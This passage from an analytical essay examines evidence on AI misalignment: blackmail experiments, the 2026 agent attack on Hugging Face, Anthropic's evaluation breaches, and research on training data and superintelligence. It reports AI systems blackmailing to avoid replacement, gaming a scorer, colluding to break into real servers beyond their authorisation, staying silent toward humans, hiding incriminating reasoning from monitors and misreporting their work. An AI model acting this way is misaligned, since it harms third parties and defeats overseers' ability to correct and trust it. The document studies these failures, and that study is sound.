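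The researchers tested sixteen models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes passages from Anthropic's report. In them, the company writes that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do this kind of harm, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

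The percentages show how often models chose blackmail in a situation designed to make it attractive. The researchers had blocked the easier ways out and put the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails. Thriller readers would recognize the affair as material for blackmail, and a model trained on thrillers might just have continued the plot.

One result counts against the idea that models resort to blackmail because they are playing a villain for an audience. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it concluded were real and 6.5% of those it concluded were tests. If it had been playing to an audience, blackmail should have been more common in the runs it took to be tests. But the researchers couldn't choose which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led it to call a run real may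 also have made blackmail more likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent was given a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

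Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find something useful there. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

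OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning (the text a model writes to itself before it acts). Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

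| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the automatic scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, but information about the scorer was the main one for around 60 of them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the text, so they spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and they could have handed in the text on the first evening and passed.

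Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. More than 90% of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part. A few refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Across all the records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that told anyone.

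These counts are less certain than they look. The investigators had six days and too much text to read, so they used AI agents to classify it and didn't have time to check the table of motives in detail. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself produced about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

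### Hostility, misalignment or poor containment?

Hardly anything in the records suggests hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents attacked the company to look for clues about a test.

The agents didn't show much attachment to survival either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run and fail their task, because the results might help the others cheat. One asked for permission to try and got it on condition that it accepted "permadeath", a video game term. Fighting to stay switched on and giving up a run for the group can both be ways to get a higher score, for the agent itself or for the others. This behavior fits the theory of instrumental convergence better than it fits Skynet. So does OpenAI's observation that some agents stopped working on their own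 tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later.

Containment failed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' messages crashed the software store on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted the tests within days. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July.

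OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that apply to the models its customers use, to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI found that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

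But poor containment doesn't explain why the agents chose to get out. They had instructions to use one particular flaw, recognised that they were doing something else, and kept going. That is misalignment in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI's account of the cause resembles the boat race. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents tried increasingly often to access hidden files and scoring code, and training then rewarded them for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

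People could still shut the agents down, and eventually did, so they hadn't fully lost control. But for more than a week, nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to shut them down. Wiener warned about this kind of delay in 1960.

### Three more break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed.

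Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The models hadn't escaped from anything. A model looking for an invented target could therefore find a real one. The three models behaved differently when signs of this appeared.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
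|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the name of the invented target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped piece of software, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

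Anthropic says it saw no model "pursuing a goal of its own" and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model, which had good reason to believe what it had been told and stopped when it learned otherwise. It seems generous to Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model's reasoning identified the company as real, and in two it argued that a real company must be part of the exercise. That argument is a weak excuse, because taking part in an exercise doesn't give anyone permission to enter a stranger's property.

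The newest of the three models behaved best, which might mean that models are improving. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this, because the models faced different situations that were not designed for comparison.

### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In the 1970s several psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported remarkable conversations. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", admirers thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics replied that she might have been pointing out some water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, hoping to show that apes could make sentences. He later studied film of Nim and found that the chimpanzee had mostly been copying his teachers.

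Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, risks repeating the mistakes of earlier research on apes. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, so it is hard to claim they don't take the subject seriously.

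The blackmail experiment is open to all three complaints. Anthropic compared its models to a trusted colleague who turns against the company, and wrote that the blackmail came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". Readers will probably picture a cornered employee. A plainer description is that the model produced text about its options and then an email containing a threat. The text about its options may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the email, just as Claude's account of how it added numbers was wrong.

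The same caution applies to the agents in July. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but this doesn't show that it was thrilled. People write that when they make discoveries, so a model that learned from their writing would be likely to write it too.

However, some of the criticism doesn't apply to the 2026 events. OpenAI's staff hadn't invented an affair or hinted at a message board, and they wanted the agents to stay where they were. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, so it wasn't one striking anecdote picked from thousands of dull runs. The events can also be described without words that imply human motives. Programs used passwords that nobody had authorised them to use and copied private files, and Hugging Face had to clean up its servers whether or not the programs "wanted" to get in.

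Role-play is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both companies had asked their models to act as hackers, and a model that has spent a week attacking software may carry on the same way when it should stop. If so, the same model might behave well as a bookkeeper. That would make the danger narrower, but companies do want models for security work, and a model that takes the role of hacker too far could do harm.

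Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Summerfield and colleagues, writing a year before the attack, wanted better research on scheming, not less. A count of how many agents joined, refused or considered telling someone is closer to what they asked for than a story about one chatbot.

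### Are newer models better behaved?

Developers say their systems are improving, and they have some evidence. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in the system card, or safety document, it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its tasks.

A result from the AI Security Institute seems to support the fear. The institute put OpenAI's models in simulated security tests and recorded how often they attacked a target outside their instructions by tampering with software the target relied on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. Astra sometimes invented false identities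 to deceive software developers, and in some tests it carried on after being told explicitly that anything not listed was off limits.

Both findings could be true. The institute tested Astra without its usual safeguards and acknowledged that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Only successful attacks count as completed, so part of the increase could also reflect greater skill rather than a greater willingness to attack. That would not much comfort anyone worried about a superintelligence, because skill would keep growing.

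OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse by the company's own standards, and in late September the company shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded what users had authorised without checking with them and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The agents in July were also persistent. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't give up, which makes this fault harder to remove than one with no commercial value.

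The decision is some evidence that a company's own safety tests can stop a product. It also makes the favourable ratings a little more believable, since a company that always passed its own models would deserve less trust. But OpenAI and Anthropic choose most of the tests and could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the results.

Companies also seem to be getting faster at noticing trouble. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, the equivalent alarm came eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Two and a half hours is a big improvement, but still a long time for software that can try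 thousands of things a minute.

This kind of monitoring depends largely on reading a model's written reasoning. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, points out that by OpenAI's own account Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and often recognises when it is being tested. If later models share these traits, a clean record will be weaker evidence than it is now.

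### From these systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and some of their worst behaviour happened because they were rather stupid. The agents in July attacked a company to get round a check that didn't exist. A more capable system might have worked out that the task was broken and said so. Developers can also correct the failures they see, so this behaviour may not persist in later systems. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and ask when a task looks impossible.

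Most of today's models have had no realistic chance of gaining power over anyone, so the fact that they haven't done so is little evidence of what they would do if they could. The agents that unexpectedly got a chance in July mostly took it. They were easy to investigate afterwards because they wrote down their plans in something close to English and made little effort to hide them from people.

Claude Mythos 5 shows how getting better at telling a test from the real world could make a model either safer or more dangerous. Before it published its booby-trapped software, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged it. A model that was better at telling the difference would probably have stopped there and spared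 fifteen systems. But the same skill would let a model with worse aims behave perfectly in every test.

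## Can stories about hostile machines affect how real ones behave?

A language model learns to predict how text will continue, and its training text includes many stories about computers that turn on people. When a company then tells the model that it is an AI, the model may behave like the AIs in those stories. If so, people who wrote about their fear of hostile machines have made such machines a little more likely.

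### Playing the part of an AI

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. The company that runs the chatbot starts each conversation with a hidden description of a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model produces what that character would plausibly say next. The part can change as the conversation goes on. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which a person would think of an object and stick to it, but a model may never settle on one. If you ask the model to reveal the object and then regenerate its reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

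The roles a language model can play come from its training text. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues think the program was continuing the conversation as a character with a survival instinct would, not that anything in it wanted to live. They mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as films from which a model could learn the role of an AI that attacks people to save itself, and warn that "life will imitate art, quite literally". A program that is only playing a role can still cause real harm, such as leading someone to send money to a fraudulent account.

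Role-play in this sense doesn't need an audience. Characters in a story treat the story as real, so role-play could explain the blackmail even in runs that Claude Opus 4 concluded were real.

Stories about robots may not be the main source of the role, though. Nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a human who would rather not die, so a model could learn to talk about survival without any science fiction. Shanahan and colleagues were also describing models that companies hadn't yet adjusted with ratings, and they weren't sure how well the explanation holds afterwards.

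In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier led the work on shuffled rewards, published an essay on what he called self-fulfilling misalignment. The hypothesis is that text about badly behaved AI makes real AI systems behave badly. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

### An experiment with the training text

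Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, from news stories to HAL 9000, replacing about 9% of the main collection. To the text for other versions, they added documents about AI systems that behaved either badly or well. Existing AI models wrote these documents in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots, and they made up about 1% of the text.

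The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two actions to choose from, one of them bad. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action, before and after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For the second column, the researchers also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

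| Text about AI | Bad choices before assistant training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added only in the last tenth | 67% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added only in the last tenth | 6% | 14% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so guessing could explain 45% and 51%, but not 67% or 9%. The researchers had written the extra documents about the same situations as these questions, which may make the results look better. But they also tested the models on 1,503 questions about which they had written nothing. On those, adding good behaviour throughout training cut the rate of bad choices from 40% to 6%. Adding bad behaviour throughout made no difference, though adding it late raised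 the rate to 60%.

Surprisingly, the model in the third row of the table, which was trained from the start on extra text showing bad behaviour, ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training can remove a kind of behaviour more easily when a model has already learned clearly what it is. But adding the same sort of text late made the model behave worse than the ordinary one, so the effect depends on when the text is added.

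This is good evidence that what people write about AI can influence a model, but weaker evidence that the influence matters much in the systems people use. The models were small, the researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and a model's choice between two answers is easier to measure than what it does with an email account. Assistant training also matters a great deal. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained in the usual way by other researchers, chose the bad action only 8% of the time when given the same instruction.

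Tice and colleagues also tested fiction, though it was not their main focus. They added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These helped much less than the documents about specific dangers. Most of a novel is about other characters and the scenery, and a small model may not be able to work out from such a story how an AI should treat its successor.

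### Anthropic blames the internet, and its own training

In May 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' attempts at blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted by Euronews (2026). This explanation was convenient for the company, since it meant the fault began in other people's writing.

In the company's more self-critical technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they mostly blame gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the blackmail test gave the model an email account and a job to do. They think the model treated this unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving as AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4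 behaved worse when the instructions called it by another name, perhaps because the safety training had shaped a character called Claude.

To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on newly written stories about AIs that behaved admirably. The model misbehaved less, even though none of the stories was written to address blackmail. Training on a large collection of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. The researchers aren't sure whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

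The improvement doesn't prove that the old stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. To show that science fiction was to blame, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without it and see whether that model still resorted to blackmail.

Other changes helped at least as much as the stories. Training a model on examples of an AI declining to do wrong, in situations much like the tests, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Anthropic also made the instructions in its safety exercises more varied and added software tools.

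According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 had practised on similar situations, and later models may have seen descriptions of the test in their training text. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of 2026, to that kind of training, so science fiction probably had little to do with it.

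### Stories without any robots

A model can also pick up bad behaviour from stories about people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until the other person is insulting, and then gives advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

The model then did the same to users. It gave harmful advice, such as a way round the safety device on a kitchen circuit, in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. Describing a character's body language also changed another model's preferences. After stories in which a helpful character stiffened at the mention of spreadsheets, the model chose spreadsheet work less often.

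Models picked up more from characters who resembled them. In one experiment's stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model picked up the habit of talking about bees. By this reasoning, HAL, who is courteous and useful until he starts killing the crew, might be a worse influence on a chatbot than the Terminator. However, the experiment used only human characters, and it used thousands of very similar stories at the end of training, which should have a much stronger effect than the same stories scattered through billions of pages.

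### Changing what models learn from

One proposal is to filter out text about hostile AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment this helped, though much less than adding good examples did. But a model that knows nothing about the dangers of AI can't help the people working on them, and it may first encounter the idea of hostile AI in a user's message or on a website. Filtering would also miss a good deal. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, explains that models can infer a whole character by combining clues that are individually harmless.

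Adding text about well-behaved AI looks more promising. A group called Hyperstition collected hundreds of thousands of such stories, and Tice and colleagues used some of them. The extra text lowered their models' average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, which a company might accept for a large gain in safety. Many of their documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so the model still learns what the danger is.

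Leaving the text alone takes the least work, and it is defensible if later training can correct whatever the model has absorbed. OLMo 2's result offers some evidence that it can. But later training may miss situations nobody thought of, as Anthropic's did, and stories are especially gloomy about the machines that people fear most. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem could get much worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AI. The Budapest students struggled to describe a good future with AI in any detail, and a model trained on what people have written may have just as little material to draw on.

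A sceptic could reply that a machine isn't safe if stories can change whether it behaves well or badly. That seems right about present models. A hundred stories were enough to change how a finished commercial product treated rude customers. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not protect a model from a known problem in which training it to do one bad thing makes it behave worse in general. A superintelligence would come across every argument and story that its makers had left out, so it would have to keep behaving well after reading them.

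People's characters also depend partly on the stories they heard as children, but most adults can watch a film about a murderer without becoming violent. The influence of early stories is alarming only if later ones can easily undo it. Companies have to train their models on something, so they may as well choose text that makes a good character more likely, as long as they don't treat that choice as proof that they have succeeded.

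None of this gives people much reason to keep quiet about the risk. One more frightening novel adds almost nothing to the text models already learn from, and a worried company can leave it out of its training data. If people stopped discussing how AI might go wrong, they would find it harder to notice faults, pass laws or decide whether they wanted a superintelligence at all. They also couldn't withdraw the old stories. For example, anyone training a model can download Butler's 1863 call for war to the death against the machines for free.

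## Would a person want it if control were assured?

Butler wanted to destroy even machines that would make kind masters. Most people who oppose a superintelligence have never had to decide whether they agree, because nobody can offer them a safe one. Suppose somebody could. The machine does what the people in charge of it ask, they can correct it or switch it off at any time, and everyone has good evidence of this. Anyone whose only objection was that we might lose control of it should now accept it. But people might still object to whoever is in charge of it, or dislike the life it would give them.

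### Cures, and the cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a superintelligence to speed up medicine so much that doctors could cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health. It wouldn't save everyone immediately, but each day of delay would put off the cures by a day. If people will die without a safe superintelligence, anyone who refuses it therefore owes them an explanation.

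Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the benefits in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. They would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. He thinks a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

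Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. He thinks this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut deaths from cancer by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and extend human life to about 150 years. He also hopes that billions of people would escape poverty. Amodei sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in these predictions. He partly acknowledges this when he says that companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology.

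His account also gives people a reason not to build a superintelligence. He points out that cells grow at their own speed, that trials on people take years, and that some systems are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict. If those limits cause most of the delay, a machine far beyond the best biologists might not produce cures much sooner than one that equalled them. Someone could therefore welcome AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and still refuse any machine with greater general intelligence than people have. But nobody knows which diseases the less intelligent machines would leave uncured, and a patient with two years to live would have good reason to want the machine that might find a cure sooner.

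Knowledge is another reason to say yes. A physicist might want a superintelligence just to find out what dark matter is. But people might not be able to follow the answer. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that counting years of life leaves out other things people want, such as living in a world they understand.

### Making way for successors

Some people would welcome a superintelligence even if it took humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988), before Hanson did, that intelligent machines would be our descendants. Moravec later wrote that people should treat these machines as good parents treat their children, giving them every advantage and stepping aside when people have nothing more to contribute.

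Richard Sutton, who shared computer science's Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, thinks the succession from humans to machines is inevitable. He argues that no single authority can stop the research, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. In a 2025 interview he said people could choose to see these machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

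Even if Sutton's prediction is right, it doesn't show that anyone should be pleased. Few people celebrate death, though it has been inevitable so far. As with Hanson's argument, the comparison with children works only if the successors let older generations keep their homes. If control were assured, people could decline to hand it over to successors, or put off the decision for a thousand years.

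Humanists reply that greater intelligence isn't enough to make successors worth having. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation with marvellous technology but no conscious beings, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If machines that felt nothing replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy what the machines achieved.

Successors with rich and happy lives would be harder to refuse. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that people could reasonably side with humanity anyway. They wouldn't need to prove that humans matter most to the universe, just as a father doesn't need to prove that his daughter is the most gifted child in a burning building before he saves her. This argument gives people a good reason to resist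 removal, but a weaker reason to refuse a machine that would leave them where they are.

### Who would give the orders?

An obedient machine will do harm if the people it obeys want it to. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If they followed orders like mercenaries, a dictator or a rogue company that controlled them might gain power over the whole world.

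Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled the same day. An army of perfectly controlled machines would have kept obeying him. Better control therefore strengthens the objection that a tyrant could use such machines to stay in power, and a person who worries mainly about tyrants could reasonably prefer a machine that sometimes disobeys.

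The makers of a superintelligence could train it to refuse some orders. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Governments could also require several independent bodies to agree before a superintelligence did anything drastic, or ensure that rival countries had equally capable machines. But a company could retrain its machine to obey, and countries with equally capable machines might fight each other.

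For people who refuse on this ground, the refusal is still conditional. They might accept a superintelligence if they trusted the world's laws and institutions to govern it well, but engineering could not meet that condition.

### Having nothing useful to do

A machine that served everyone fairly could still leave people without a purpose. Amodei doubts that a task becomes meaningless because an AI system could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and he says this doesn't seem to bother them much. He gives himself as an example: he might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that somebody else is quicker. He expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships. He also suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives pointless because we don't hunt.

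Some people do mind being surpassed. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, retired in 2019, three years after losing a match to a computer program. He explained that even if he became the best human player, there would still be something he couldn't defeat. Most other professionals kept playing, and many now use programs to improve. Losing to a program may matter less to players who love the game than to those who need to be the best at it.

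Amodei's cycling is also a hobby, and many people want to be needed. A nurse may be tired of her job and still value knowing that patients would suffer without her. In the early 1930s, researchers visited Marienthal, an Austrian village where the factory had closed, and found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books than before, even though they had far more free time. But they were also poor and frightened about the future, and many retired people with good pensions are content, so losing an income may do more harm than losing a job.

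Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world so advanced that even hobbies and family duties lose their practical point. A pill could keep people fitter than exercise, and a robot might comfort a crying child better than the child's parents could. He replies that people could still enjoy themselves and could set goals that only their own efforts can meet, as golfers do when they choose to get the ball into the hole with a club instead of carrying it there. Other people's wishes would also give someone things to do that no machine could do instead, such as attending the wedding of an old friend who wants them there.

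These replies seem right about much of ordinary life. They offer less to a scientist who wants to cure malaria, because a game about curing malaria wouldn't be the same as curing it. The loss of purpose might justify introducing a superintelligence slowly, or keeping some work for people, but it is a poor reason to let patients die of diseases the machine could cure.

It's harder to answer someone who feels humbled by the machine's existence, as Turing expected people to be. People might get used to it, as they got used to learning that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe and that they are related to apes. But unlike those discoveries, a smarter machine could give people better advice than their own judgement.

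### A guardian who is always right

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a similar kind of care from a mild government that would look after its citizens' needs and pleasures while keeping them in permanent childhood. He wondered whether it might eventually spare them the trouble of thinking.

A superintelligence could have this effect without giving orders. Suppose you ask it whether to take a job in another city, and it tells you you would be lonely there. You go anyway and are lonely. After a few such mistakes you start to follow its advice, first about jobs and then about whom to marry and how to vote. You could still overrule it whenever you liked, but you would nearly always be worse off if you did.

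People already follow doctors' advice without feeling like children, and they could ask a superintelligence to limit its help. A good piano teacher lets a pupil struggle with a passage that the teacher could play perfectly. A machine that understood how much people valued running their own lives could likewise let them work through problems themselves, perhaps warning them only about disasters.

This works less well for public decisions. If the machine knows where to build the flood defences and the town council wants to decide for itself, people may drown because the council chose badly. Anyone who would still let the council decide must think self-government is worth some lives. That isn't absurd. Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, campaigned for independence under the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". The comparison is imperfect,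 because the British governed the colony largely for their own benefit and the imagined machine would not. But many people who wanted independence would have wanted it even if the British had governed much better.

The wish for self-government is probably the best case for an unconditional refusal. It doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes, and better engineering would only make the machine's advice harder to ignore. The weakness of this case is that one person who values self-government this highly would be deciding for everyone, including people who would gladly give up some of it for a cure.

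### Obedient machines and powerless people

The most worrying possibility may be that people lose control even if every machine obeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on their owners funded most public spending, companies and governments would have less reason to care what ordinary people wanted.

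Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less need of a prosperous or cooperative population, and is often less responsive to its citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil.

Each decision may look reasonable on its own. A manager replaces her staff with AI systems because a competitor has done so and is undercutting her. A minister lets an AI system draft regulations because it drafts them better, and companies use AI systems to lobby him for favourable ones. Culture could change similarly, as machines produce more of the songs and arguments people hear. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist, because people with less money have less political influence and can't easily vote to get the money back.

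Amodei shares part of this worry. He thinks people will keep their jobs as long as AI does only 90% of the work, because the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run, however, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economy no longer makes sense. He mentions a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) as one possible part of the solution, but admits that nobody has worked out a good solution yet.

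People could see this coming and act while they still had influence. Voters could give every citizen a share in the machines, and an honest superintelligence could warn people that they were losing power. But a government that relied wholly on machines might have no reason to listen to anyone, and the shares would be worth little if citizens couldn't enforce their rights to them.

People could disagree about whether control was assured in this case. Each owner could switch off their machines but would lose too much by doing so, and people as a whole could not change direction. A careful person who asked for proof of control would therefore want to know about the owners' circumstances as well as the machines.

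### Do people's objections survive proof?

A few survey questions give some idea of how people would react to a machine that was proven to work well. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults who should read their medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at doing so. Even so, 81% wanted both an AI tool and a human to read their scans, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI.

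So 95% wanted a human involved, but 84% were happy to involve the AI, and only 14% rejected it altogether even though it was the better reader. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, took the answers as a sign that people don't trust AI. That is plausible, but a patient might also want both because the human and the AI would notice different mistakes, or because she wants a person to explain the result and take responsibility for it.

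In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and set their tasks and schedule. They may prefer a machine that helps to one that gives orders. But the pollsters didn't ask them to assume the program would be a good boss, so some may have objected only because they expected a bad one.

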